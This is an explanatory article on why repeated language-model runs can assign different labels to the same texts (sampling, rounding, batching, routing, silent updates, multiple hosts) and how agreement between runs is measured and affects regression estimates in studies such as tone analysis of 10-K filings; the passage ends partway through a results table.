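# Do repeated runs of a language model give the same text labels, and does it matter for regression results?

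## How labels from a language model become data in a study

Text annotation means giving each text in a collection a category or a score according to written instructions. Political scientists mark speeches as civil or uncivil, education researchers score how specific a student's goals are, and finance researchers sort sentences from company reports into positive, negative and neutral. Researchers usually then average the labels, compare them between groups or put them into a regression. The resulting average, test result or coefficient is the downstream estimate, which is what the study was done to obtain.

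People used to label texts by hand. Later, researchers used word lists for part of the work, and then classifiers that learn from hand-labelled examples. In the last few years they have turned to large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar products, which take instructions in plain language and can label texts without any examples. But the same request, sent twice, can return two different labels. In *Randomness In Large Language Models*, Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026) conclude that researchers should treat such outputs as draws from a distribution rather than fixed measurements.

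### From a company filing to a coefficient

Companies listed in the United States file an annual report called a 10-K. In its Management's Discussion and Analysis (MD&A) section, managers explain the year's results and describe what they expect next. Li (2010), in *The Information Content of Forward-Looking Statements in Corporate Filings*, tested whether the tone of those expectations predicts later earnings. Li used a classifier to label the tone of each forward-looking statement, averaged the labels, and regressed later earnings on the average. A more positive tone was associated with higher earnings, even after controlling for other predictors of performance. A language model can replace the classifier without changing the rest of the design.

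The first step is to split the filings into sentences. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, did this for 5,000 firms with filings from 2018 to 2024. They drew two sentences at random from each MD&A and kept only sentences of at least 100 characters that end in a period, to exclude headings and fragments. That left 10,000 sentences, which is enough to test a model's consistency, but a study of the firms themselves needs far more. Yuan (2025), in *Specific Signals in a Noisy World*, used an automatic classifier to label the MD&A sentences of 69,677 filings. The average MD&A had 329 sentences, or roughly 23 million in all, which is too many for a team of coders to read.

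The next step is to write the prompt, the text sent to the model along with the sentences. Wang and Wang tell the model that it is an experienced financial analyst, instruct it to classify each sentence by whether it contains forward-looking information, and require a "Yes" or "No" beside each sentence's number, in a format that software can read. A second, similar prompt has the model classify each sentence as positive, negative or neutral. Each request contains ten sentences, so one pass over the collection takes 1,000 requests.

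Their prompt never defines "forward-looking", so what counts as forward-looking depends on the model's training. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, recommend stating explicitly what belongs in each category. Their template gives every category a definition, lists of signals that a text does or does not belong, and, for similar categories, a question that decides between them. For the tone of a forward-looking sentence, a researcher might define "positive" as an expectation of higher sales, profit or cash flow, and add that a routine assurance about having enough cash does not count.

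The labels then become numbers. Suppose the researcher scores a positive sentence +1, a neutral one 0 and a negative one −1. If firm $i$ has $n_i$ forward-looking sentences and $s_{ij}$ is the score of sentence $j$, the firm's tone is the average

$$T_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} s_{ij}$$

and the regression is

$$E_i = \alpha + \beta T_i + \gamma' X_i + \varepsilon_i$$

$E_i$ is next year's earnings, $X_i$ stands for control variables such as firm size and current performance, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of earnings the regression doesn't explain. The coefficient $\beta$ is the difference in earnings associated with a one-unit difference in tone between otherwise similar firms.

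Readers of the finished article see $\beta$, its standard error and a p-value, but not the individual labels that were combined into $T_i$. In Yuan's filings, the average MD&A contained 57 forward-looking sentences. At that length, changing one label from neutral to positive raises the firm's tone by 1/57, or about 0.018, and changing five raises it by nearly 0.09. Whether shifts of that size matter for $\beta$ depends on how much tone differs between firms and on which firms' labels change.

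### Why a word list gives the same answer twice

A dictionary method counts how many words in a text appear on a list of positive words and how many appear on a list of negative ones. The same text and lists always give the same counts. Naive Bayes, the classifier that Li used, learns from hand-labelled sentences how often each word occurs in each category. For a new sentence, it combines those frequencies into a score for each category and returns the category with the highest score. The frequencies don't change after training, so the same sentence always gets the same label.

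The same holds for later classifiers, including Yuan's, that are built on BERT, a neural network that reads a text and outputs category scores. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera describe such a classifier as performing a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations on fixed weights. If the software environment stays the same, the same sentence gets the same scores and therefore the same label.

A language model of the ChatGPT kind produces text, and a label is just a very short text. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, explain the mechanism as an enormous extension of logistic regression. The model turns everything in the prompt into a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$. Every token in its vocabulary (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) has its own list of weights, $\mathbf{w}_i$, and the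 probability that token $t_i$ comes next is

$$P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{w}_i^{\top}\mathbf{h})}{\sum_k \exp(\mathbf{w}_k^{\top}\mathbf{h})}$$

The model calculates a probability for each label, say 0.60 for "positive", 0.35 for "neutral" and 0.05 for "negative", and the software then has to pick one. If it draws at random in those proportions, the same sentence is labeled "positive" in about six of every ten runs.

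A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the label usually stays the same across runs. Fang and colleagues warn that small differences can still occur, for reasons such as the way a provider schedules work on its servers.

The weights of a downloaded language model are as fixed as BERT's. Variation comes from how the software picks each token and from the systems around the model, which a commercial provider's customers cannot hold fixed. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera contrast deterministic classifiers with language models that are probabilistic by nature, which accurately describes what researchers see but overstates the underlying difference.

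A repeatable instrument can still be a poor one. Li also measured tone with three widely used dictionaries, which give the same scores each time they are run on the same text, but none of the three measures positively predicted future performance. *Is Positive Sentiment in Corporate Annual Reports Informative?*, a later study that replaces word lists with deep learning, identifies negation as one difficulty with such lists. A list that counts "profitable" as good news will also count it in "not yet profitable".

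### Runs, replicability and robustness

A run is one complete pass of the same model, prompt and settings over the same texts. Wang and Wang made 50 runs for each task between late December 2024 and mid-February 2025, at varying times of day and with the temperature at zero. For the 10,000 MD&A sentences, this produced half a million forward-looking labels per model. They gave every run a different seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator, because using a single seed could have suppressed some of the variation they wanted to measure. Their models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) are now old, but the same design can be used with any successor.

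In an ordinary study, the researcher labels the texts once and then runs the regression, so there is no such spread to examine. In Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's terms, the researcher has one draw from a distribution and does not know how wide the distribution is.

They distinguish replicability from robustness. Replicability, in a definition they take from Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024), means that the same data, code and model give the same reported results. Since a language model may not return identical labels, they relax this standard and count a replication as successful if it recovers about the same distribution of results, within margins that the researchers fix beforehand. One margin they suggest is two standard deviations around the original mean performance. Robustness means that the finding holds on the same data when the researcher switches to another reasonable model, version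 or prompt. A result can be replicable without being robust, for example if one model gives a positive $\beta$ in every run and an equally defensible model gives a negative one in every run.

Researchers use "reproducibility" in different senses. For Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, it means that the same model applied to new data produces similar findings. They note that some disciplines and authorities, such as the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, swap the meanings of reproducibility and replicability. Wang and Wang's title also uses "reproducibility" in a sense closer to what Timoneda and Vallejo Vera call replicability.

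### Noise that changes and error that stays

Suppose a researcher runs a model ten times to label two sentences from an MD&A. The first is "We expect the restructuring to bring costs back to last year's level." One reader takes this as good news, another as an admission that costs had risen too much. The model labels it "positive" in six runs and "neutral" in four. The second is "We believe our cash will cover our needs for the next twelve months." Trained coders working from the written definitions mark this stock phrase neutral, but the model labels it "positive" in all ten runs.

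Count "positive" as 1 and anything else as 0. Write $L_{ir}$ for the label of sentence $i$ in run $r$, $\bar{L}_i$ for the model's average label over many runs, and $c_i$ for the correct label. Then

$$L_{ir} = c_i + (\bar{L}_i - c_i) + (L_{ir} - \bar{L}_i)$$

The first bracket is persistent error, the gap between the model's average label and the correct one. The second is run-level noise, which varies when the researcher repeats the run without changing anything. For the cash sentence, the average is 1 and the correct label is 0, so the persistent error is 1 and the noise is 0. For the restructuring sentence, if the average is 0.6, the noise is +0.4 in a run that returns "positive" and −0.6 in a run that does not.

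The restructuring sentence also has some persistent error. If the coders finally settle on "positive", the model's average is 0.4 too low, and if they settle on "neutral", it is 0.6 too high. A yes-or-no label that changes between runs can never be right on average, but a label that stays the same can still be wrong, as the cash sentence shows. The consistent error is more dangerous in practice, because rerunning the model reveals the problem with the restructuring sentence but makes the cash sentence's label look certain.

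Fang and colleagues give a real example of what looks like the second kind. They had a model score ten conversations in which students set themselves a study goal, from 0 (vague) to 2 (specific), and compared its scores with those of experts. The model matched the experts on three conversations and scored the other seven one point too high. In its explanation for one of the high scores, the model described the goal as measurable and actionable, which are different qualities from being specific. Ten conversations is a small sample, but errors that are all in the same direction suggest that the prompt didn't define the category clearly enough, and a second run with the same prompt would very probably repeat them.

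Their guide divides annotation error into random and systematic, which is a different distinction from the one between noise and persistent error. A model may misread scattered sentences, scoring some too high and others too low with no pattern, and make the same mistakes in every run. This error is random across texts but persistent across runs, so repeating the runs will not remove it. To detect it, a researcher needs a hand-coded sample, a subset of the texts labelled by trained people, whose labels the study treats as correct.

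Human coders' labels vary too. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera note that two trained coders with the same instructions also produce different labels, and that one coder who came back after a year would probably label some texts differently. This variation is cheaper to measure with a small language model, because fifty runs fit within an ordinary research budget and rehiring a team of coders fifty times would not.

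Because repeated runs cost little, researchers can also misuse them. Wang and Wang coin the term "G-hacking" for generating several sets of outputs and reporting the one that supports the hypothesis, by analogy with p-hacking, the search through many analyses for a significant p-value. They judge the risk relatively low for most work in finance and accounting. Even without G-hacking, a study's conclusion may depend on which run its author happened to get. High agreement between runs makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point out that a few changed labels can still move a coefficient if they fall on observations that strongly influence the regression.

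## Why the same request can return a different label

Coqueret and colleagues attribute differences between runs to deliberate sampling, numerical rounding, expert routing and silent model updates. They point out that setting the temperature to zero removes only the sampling. The label can also depend on which company handles the request, because several may host the same model on different machines.

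### Random draws and the temperature setting

Temperature enters the probability formula from the previous section as a divisor. If $z_i$ is the score, or logit, that the model gives token $t_i$ (written $\mathbf{w}_i^{\top}\mathbf{h}$ there), the token's probability at temperature $T$ is

$$P_T(t_i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/T)}$$

Suppose only two labels are possible for a sentence, "positive" with a logit of 1.0 and "neutral" with a logit of 0.5. At temperature $T$, the probability of "positive" depends only on the 0.5 gap between the logits and is $1/(1+e^{-0.5/T})$.

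| Temperature | Probability of "positive" | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Engineers call the limiting case, a temperature of zero, greedy decoding.

The gap between the logits matters as much as the temperature. If the gap were 5 instead of 0.5, "positive" would have a probability of 0.99 even at a temperature of 1. Sampling therefore rarely changes a label unless two labels score almost equally, as in the sentence about restructuring costs.

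A seed fixes the random number that the software compares with these probabilities, but it has no effect on the probabilities themselves. At a temperature of 1, "positive" covers the range from 0 to 0.6225 in the example and "neutral" covers the rest, so a random number of 0.6220 gives "positive". If the probability of "positive" comes out as 0.6215 in the next run, the same random number gives "neutral". On a busy server, the random number may also change. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), a post about the model-serving program SGLang, explains that the standard routine for drawing tokens does not repeat reliably when the server processes several requests together. Commercial providers promise little repeatability. OpenAI, for example, says in its documentation that outputs "will mostly be identical" if the seed, the settings and a code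 for the server's configuration all match, as tianpan.co's *The deterministic seed your provider treated as a hint not a contract* (2026) notes.

### Rounding, and the other requests on the server

Greedy decoding would return the same label every time if the logits were always the same. They often differ slightly because each logit is the result of very long sums, and computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) illustrates this with numbers that keep only three significant digits, so 1230 plus 23.4 comes to 1250. This rounding makes the result depend on the order of addition. Adding 4 to 1000 gives 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 plus 8 rounds to 1010.

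The order of addition changes because servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the graphics processor (GPU) divides up the work differently for batches of different sizes. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one request needs the sum of four numbers, $a$ to $d$. If the request is alone, the GPU splits the sum between two of its processing units to keep both busy, and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If three other requests arrive at the same moment, each unit has enough to do without splitting, and the GPU computes $a+b+c+d$ from left to right. The two results can differ in their last digits. A request's result can therefore depend on how many other requests are in its batch, though not on their text.

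The calculations that a model needs to produce text are repeatable as long as the batch is the same. Engineers used to blame the variation on parallel computation itself, because they thought the order of addition depended on which processing unit finished first. Thinking Machines Lab tested this by repeating one matrix multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times, and got exactly the same result each time. The batch changes with how busy the server is, which a customer cannot see or control, so the results look random from outside.

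The company then asked an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The runs produced 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long. The first 102 tokens were the same in every run. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the company replaced the routines for addition with ones whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 runs gave the same answer.

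The size of the rounding errors depends on the number format. Most models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, while the 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small open models with greedy decoding under twelve set-ups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. On MATH500, a set of maths problems, one model's answers diverged between set-ups for more than 90% of the problems in BF16 and 2.2% in FP32. The same model's accuracy on a harder test, AIME'24, had a standard deviation across set-ups of 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so a single answer moves the score by more than three points, but the difference between formats is too large to be explained by the small number of problems.

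These rounding differences change the output only where two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from the same experiments, one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another put "have" ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Rounding therefore affects the same kind of sentence as sampling does, but much less often. *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* (Messina and Scotta, 2026) proposes measuring the variation that remains at temperature zero as the temperature at which a perfectly stable model would vary equally often.

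An annotation label has more chances to change between runs when the model writes a longer answer. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared a model's answers on an otherwise idle server with its answers to the same requests on a busy one. Typically, the first few hundred tokens matched, but the text diverged quickly after the first mismatch. A one-word label has only one point where a mismatch can occur, while a label that follows a paragraph of explanation has a hundred or more, any of which can lead to a different label.

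### Expert sub-networks and hidden reasoning

Many large models today are mixtures of experts, in which a small component called the router sends each token to only a few of many sub-networks, the experts. The router chooses experts by score, so a tiny rounding difference can send a token through different weights and produce a larger numerical difference. In some designs, each expert can also process only a limited number of tokens per batch, and any excess tokens go elsewhere. The processing of one request then depends directly on what other customers have sent.

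How much variation routing adds in practice is uncertain. In the judgment of an engineer writing on a personal blog, tianpan.co, the effect of batching is small in ordinary models and potentially larger in mixtures of experts. In the Feynman experiment, the answers of Qwen3-235B, a mixture of experts, became identical once the sums no longer depended on the batch. This suggests that routing mainly amplifies rounding differences.

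Reasoning models write a long text, which the customer often cannot see, before they answer. For the restructuring sentence, one such text might begin with the savings that managers expect and end in "positive", while another begins with the rise in costs and ends in "neutral". Yuan and colleagues found that near-ties between tokens are especially common in reasoning models, whose texts also run to thousands of tokens. In BF16, the accuracy of the two reasoning models they tested on AIME'24 varied by 5 to 9 percentage points between set-ups, compared with about 2 points for the two models without reasoning.

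A test of commercial models in October 2026 found that labels were more consistent across runs with reasoning on than with it off. A long reasoning text gives runs more opportunities to diverge, but it may also settle a doubtful case before the model produces the label.

### Fourteen commercial deployments

Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through both its maker's own service and a cloud platform, for a total of fourteen deployments. The models had to judge from public documents whether a blood glucose meter met a requirement, for example that a study had included at least two meters. They had to answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine", give a reason and quote their evidence. Suzuki sent each of 70 such requests to every deployment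 five times a day on two consecutive days, asking for temperature zero and a fixed seed wherever the provider accepted them.

All fourteen deployments returned more than one output for at least one request, and twelve changed at least one label. Ten of those twelve changed a label within a single day, and the other two did so only between the days.

| Model | Response to temperature zero | Requests with a changed label, maker's service | Requests with a changed label, cloud platform |
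|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | rejected | 14 of 70 | 18 of 70 |
| gpt-6-astra | rejected | 6 | 10 |
| claude-haiku-5-5 | rejected | 13 | 14 |
| claude-opus-5-5 | rejected | 11 | 10 |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | accepted | 4 | 0 |
| gemini-3.6-flash | accepted but ignored | 0 | 1 |
| gemini-3.8-flash | accepted but ignored | 0 | 0 |

The counts cover the first day, and a request counts as changed if any of its five runs gave a different label. The chance that two runs of the same request disagree is lower, at 14% for gpt-6-luna on the cloud platform, the least stable deployment.

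The usual advice to set the temperature to zero no longer works for most of these models. Eight deployments rejected the setting and ran at the provider's default. The four Google deployments accepted it, but it had no effect. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* warns that the model ignores custom temperatures, and in its guide, Google tells developers to remove the setting from their requests. Only claude-haiku-4-5, an older model, ran at temperature zero, and four of its labels still changed on one of its two routes. The Gemini models had the most stable labels even though they ignored the setting, so the lack of a temperature control does not by itself make a model's labels unstable.

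Suzuki then turned reasoning down to the lowest setting on the eight deployments that allowed it, and the number of requests with changed labels rose on seven of them. For gpt-6-luna, the number rose from 14 to 42 through OpenAI and from 18 to 43 through the cloud platform. Part of that increase came from answers that reached the length limit without a usable label, which counted as changes. When the models received only six relevant passages instead of whole documents, at least the wording of nearly every answer still changed on most deployments.

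These requests were much harder than deciding whether a sentence is forward-looking. Most contained between 30,000 and 500,000 characters, and the models had to find the relevant passage before they could judge it, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a label for a single sentence would change. The test was also small, and a request whose label changes in one run out of ten could easily return five identical answers. Suzuki works for a company that sells a competing system, but anyone with an account could repeat the test of the commercial models, which cost about $1,300.

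### Updates and daily cycles

Providers can change a model or the system that runs it without telling customers. In Suzuki's test, gemini-3.8-flash gave each request the same label in all five runs on one day. The next day, under the same model name, it gave a different label to one request sent by one route and to two sent by the other, again in all five runs. A researcher who made all the runs on one day would have found no variation in these labels. The change was clearer in the wording of the answers, which differed between two outputs at most 9% of the time when they came from the same day and 18% to 52% of the time when they came from different days. Suzuki could not determine the cause from outside the provider.

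Output may also vary with the time of day. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave the same physics problem to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours, from early August to the end of October 2025, and scored the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.63, with no upward or downward trend, but scores rose and fell in a pattern consistent with a daily rhythm that differs in shape between weekdays and weekends. These cycles accounted for about 20% of the variance, and the expected score differed by 0.14 between their highest and lowest points.

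The 20% refers to averages of ten answers, in which much of the randomness has cancelled out. In single answers, the share would be no more than a few percent. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may switch to slightly worse methods that need less computation when demand is high, but this is a hypothesis, as they could not observe the servers. They also tested only one problem and one model, at a temperature of 1. The cycles are a reason for caution, but others would need to repeat the study with annotation tasks before they could be considered an established property of language models.

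A researcher who labels filings in date order over several days risks confusing changes in the model with changes in the filings. If the 2018 filings are sent on a Friday afternoon and the 2024 filings on a Sunday night, a difference between the two years may come partly from the servers. Sending the filings in random order takes little effort and spreads any server effects evenly across the years.

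### One model, 33 hosts

Methodologists often recommend open-weight models, which anyone can download, because a provider cannot change them without notice. But large models need expensive hardware, so many researchers use them through a hosting company, or through a routing service that passes each request to one of several hosts. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, tested how this affects labels. They had models classify sentences from British party manifestos by ideology, 100 times per sentence, with the temperature at zero. They sent the requests through OpenRouter, a popular routing service, to eight open-weight models on 33 hosts. For comparison, they ran five model configurations on their own hardware. Altogether they collected about a million labels.

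None of the models was fully consistent when accessed through the routing service. Depending on the model, between 26% and 92% of sentences received the same label in all 100 runs. The labels at temperature zero were identical every time on the researchers' own hardware.

For five of the eight models, Higton and colleagues found that most of the variation arose within hosts. Requests to the same company, for the same model, came back with different labels. Labels can also vary between hosts, which may run the same weights with different software, number formats and GPUs. These differences can change results noticeably. In August 2025, Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, drew attention to a benchmark on which OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b got clearly different scores from different hosts. Using a single host would therefore remove less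 than half of the variation for the five models, though it would remove more for the other three. Higton and colleagues advise recording as much as possible about where each label came from and keeping the raw responses.

The 26% figure makes the labels look less consistent than they are, because 100 identical labels is a strict standard. If a sentence gets an unusual label in just 1% of runs, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 runs will show it. With five runs, as in the test of commercial deployments, the chance is only 5%. Shares of "always identical" labels are therefore not comparable between studies with different numbers of runs. Measures of agreement between pairs of runs avoid this problem. The study does establish the contrast with the researchers' own hardware. The advice to use open weights and temperature zero works when the researcher also controls the machine.

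### Software that repeats a run exactly

A model run on one's own hardware can also return different labels for the same request if the server handles many requests at once. Suzuki sent the 70 medical-device requests to an open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, from eight senders at the same time. With ordinary settings, the output varied for 58 requests and the label varied for five. Suzuki then switched on batch invariance, a mode in which the GPU adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and the 350 outputs showed no variation for any request.

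Two widely used free programs for running models, SGLang and vLLM, now offer such a mode. SGLang introduced its version in September 2025, within weeks of the post by Thinking Machines Lab. vLLM's documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, still describes its version as a beta feature but lists several dozen models that have passed its tests, including mixtures of experts and gpt-oss-120b. With both programs, researchers can also set a seed to repeat the same random draws at temperatures above zero.

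The price is speed, since a fixed order of addition is not the fastest one for every batch. Estimates vary widely with the model, the machine and the load:

- Thinking Machines Lab needed 42 seconds for a job that took 26 seconds in normal mode.
- LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang.
- Suzuki's run with eight senders took 18% longer.
- Gond and colleagues saw the output of a whole SGLang server fall by 56% when only one of eleven requests needed the deterministic mode.
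- Zhao and colleagues found losses of up to 74% on much larger models.

Such losses matter to a company with millions of customers, but a researcher labeling 10,000 sentences once can usually let the computer run overnight.

Engineers are working on faster methods. Zhao and colleagues use dummy entries to pad every batch to the same size while the model generates text, so the GPU can keep its fast routines and still add numbers in the same order. This produced 15% to 324% more output than the batch-invariant modes. Gond and colleagues let the model generate text at full speed, then recompute it in small portions of fixed size. If the two versions disagree, they go back to the last matching token. More than half of the requests in their tests needed no correction.

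The existing deterministic modes also have gaps. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) checked whether the logits stay exactly the same when a server changes the batch, cuts a long prompt into pieces or reuses earlier calculations. For a Llama model, vLLM's mode passed every test, and SGLang's did so with one of two settings. For a small Gemma model, both programs failed some tests of every kind. A difference in the last digit of a logit rarely changes a label, but a researcher should still test the particular model instead of relying on the name of the mode. Qin and colleagues also built their own program, with a mathematical proof that these server changes cannot affect the logits. It passed all 5,488 comparisons and generated text faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but more slowly than SGLang's.

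Most of these guarantees hold only for one type of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents ReproFuse, a method that gives identical results on different types of GPU by allowing only operations that they all round the same way. Without such a method, a colleague who repeats the analysis on a newer machine may get different labels.

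Exact repetition also hides uncertainty about labels. When two labels are nearly tied, the order of addition may determine which one a deterministic server returns. The server then returns that label in every run, which removes the run-level noise but makes any mistake persistent. Suzuki's comparison of machines gives an idea of how many labels are affected. Repeated runs agreed perfectly within each of two GPU types, even eleven days apart on the second, but 30 of 650 labels differed between the two types for identical requests. Rerunning the requests on either machine alone would not have revealed that these 30 labels were in doubt.

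## How agreement between runs is measured, and how high it is

Suppose a researcher has a model label each of 10,000 sentences "yes" or "no" for whether it is forward-looking, then repeats the run. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of sentences that get the same label both times. An invented case in which we know the model's behavior on every text helps explain what that percentage means.

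Let $p_i$ be the probability that text $i$ gets a "yes" in any one run. If the runs are independent, two of them agree on the text when both return "yes" or both return "no", which has probability

$$p_i^2 + (1-p_i)^2 = 1 - 2p_i(1-p_i)$$

Now suppose the collection contains three kinds of text:

| Kind of text | Share of texts | Probability of "yes" | Chance that two runs disagree | Share of all disagreements |
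|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear "no" | 60% | 0.02 | 3.9% | 23% |
| Clear "yes" | 30% | 0.95 | 9.5% | 28% |
| Ambiguous | 10% | 0.50 | 50% | 49% |

Two runs agree on about 90% of these texts. About half of the disagreements come from the ambiguous 10% of texts, and the other half from texts that the model labels the same way nearly every time. The 90% figure alone doesn't show this split, because another model could reach the same figure by labeling 80% of the texts identically every time and choosing between two labels at random for the other 20%.

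### Subtracting chance agreement

A high percentage is easy to reach when most texts belong to one category. A program that ignored the texts and answered "no" at random 95% of the time would also agree with itself on about 90% of them. Researchers therefore usually report kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. For two runs, Cohen's kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

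$P_o$ is the observed agreement. To get the chance agreement $P_e$, the researcher multiplies each category's share in one run by its share in the other and adds up the products. The example has 34.7% "yes" labels, so $P_e = 0.347^2 + 0.653^2 = 0.547$ and kappa is $(0.898 - 0.547)/(1 - 0.547)$, or about 0.775. The program that ignores the texts has a kappa of zero.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any number of runs. If $n_{ic}$ of $R$ runs put text $i$ in category $c$, the share of pairs of runs that agree on the text is

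$$P_i = \frac{\sum_c n_{ic}(n_{ic}-1)}{R(R-1)}$$

In an illustration by Wang and Wang, three of five runs label a text forward-looking and two don't. Of the ten possible pairs of runs, three agree on "yes" and one agrees on "no", so $P_i$, the share of pairs that agree, is 0.4. $P_o$ is the average of $P_i$ over all texts, and $P_e$ is the sum of the squared overall shares of the categories. The rest of the formula stays the same.

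Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. With unordered categories and no missing labels, alpha nearly equals Fleiss' kappa, and the two match to two decimal places in Wang and Wang's results. Alpha is more flexible because it allows for missing labels and can count a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a complete reversal.

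Many studies judge alpha by thresholds that Klaus Krippendorff proposed for human coders. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026), for example, treats 0.80 and above as reliable, 0.67 to 0.79 as tentative and anything lower as unreliable. The worked example would count as tentative even though nine labels in ten match. But these thresholds are meant for independent coders, and repeated runs are closer to one coder doing the job twice. A model that passes 0.80 on reruns is consistent, but other coders may still read the categories differently.

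### Rare categories

Kappa also depends on how common the categories are. If only the mix of the three kinds of text in the example changes, to 90% clear "no", 5% clear "yes" and 5% ambiguous, agreement between two runs rises from 90% to 93.5%, but kappa falls from 0.775 to 0.60.

In real data, kappa can also be much lower than raw agreement when one label is much more common than the others. Wang and Wang had GPT-4o-mini summarize two kinds of company text 50 times and measured the tone of each summary with a fixed classifier. For summaries of MD&As, two runs agreed on the tone 84% of the time, and kappa was 0.68. For summaries of managers' presentations to investors, two runs agreed 96% of the time, but kappa was slightly lower, at 0.65, because 94% of those summaries were positive and two runs would usually match by chance. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering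 Mechanics* (2026), three different models coded students' answers. For a category that applied to about 7% of the answers, the models agreed 95% of the time, but kappa was only 0.59.

Some researchers see this as a defect. *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026), a study of argument structure in several genres, warns that alpha makes genres dominated by one category look less reliable, although raw agreement is highest there. That is a fair objection if the question is how many labels would change in a rerun. But a regression uses the differences between texts, and for that purpose the lower value is informative. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, kappa for repeated runs of the same model equals the share of the labels' variance that comes from stable differences between texts:

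$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} = 1 - \frac{0.051}{0.227} = 0.775$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is the overall share of "yes" labels. The numerator is the variance of the run-level noise, and the denominator is the total variance. When a category is rare, texts differ less from one another, so the same amount of noise makes up a larger part of the total variance. The stable differences between texts include errors that persist across runs.

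### Texts that never change

Another common figure is the share of texts with the same label in all runs. Higton and colleagues used it for the party manifestos, and it falls as researchers add runs. With $R$ runs of a yes-or-no task, text $i$ is unanimous with probability $p_i^R + (1-p_i)^R$. In the original example this gives:

| Number of runs | Texts with identical labels in all runs |
|---|---|
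| 2 | 90% |
| 3 | 85% |
| 5 | 78% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 50 | 24% |
| 100 | 8% |

How fast the share falls as runs are added depends on how the noise is spread across texts. For the model that labels one text in five by coin toss and always gives the others the same labels, the share levels off at 80%. Reporting the share together with the agreement between two runs therefore shows whether a few texts cause most of the noise or many texts contribute a little.

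Entropy measures how evenly the runs split on a single text. If $q_{ic}$ is the share of runs that put text $i$ in category $c$, it is

$$H_i = -\sum_c q_{ic}\log q_{ic}$$

with categories that never occur counting as zero. It is zero when all runs agree and highest when every category gets the same number of runs. This makes it useful for finding the texts that a researcher should read again. An average over a collection can mislead, though, if it leaves out the unanimous texts, as Wang and Wang's does. GPT-4o-mini has an average entropy of 0.40 both in a task where 4% of sentences changed labels and in one where 44% did. Their definition also implies base-2 logarithms, but the yes-or-no results are too low for that and fit natural logarithms, with which an even split between two labels scores 0.69.

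### Fifty runs of three OpenAI models

Wang and Wang's September 2025 study, with more than 3.4 million outputs, is the most extensive test of this kind in finance and accounting. Most of their agreement figures are averages over the 1,225 possible pairs of 50 runs. Besides the MD&A sentences, they used 4,838 sentences from financial news and 1,096 from statements of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. The models placed each committee sentence on a five-step scale from "dovish" (leaning towards lower rates) to "hawkish" (leaning towards higher rates).

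| Task | Model | Agreement of two runs | Kappa | Identical in all 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking or not | GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 0.97 | 96.2% |
| | GPT-3.5-turbo | 98.1% | 0.93 | 92.2% |
| Tone of MD&A sentences (three labels) | GPT-4o-mini | 98.0% | 0.97 | 92.5% |
| | GPT-3.5-turbo | 96.9% | 0.95 | 88.5% |
| Tone of news sentences (three labels) | GPT-4o-mini | 97.8% | 0.96 | 88.3% |
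| | GPT-3.5-turbo | 96.4% | 0.94 | 81.1% |
| Central-bank sentences (five labels) | GPT-4o-mini | 88.9% | 0.86 | 55.7% |
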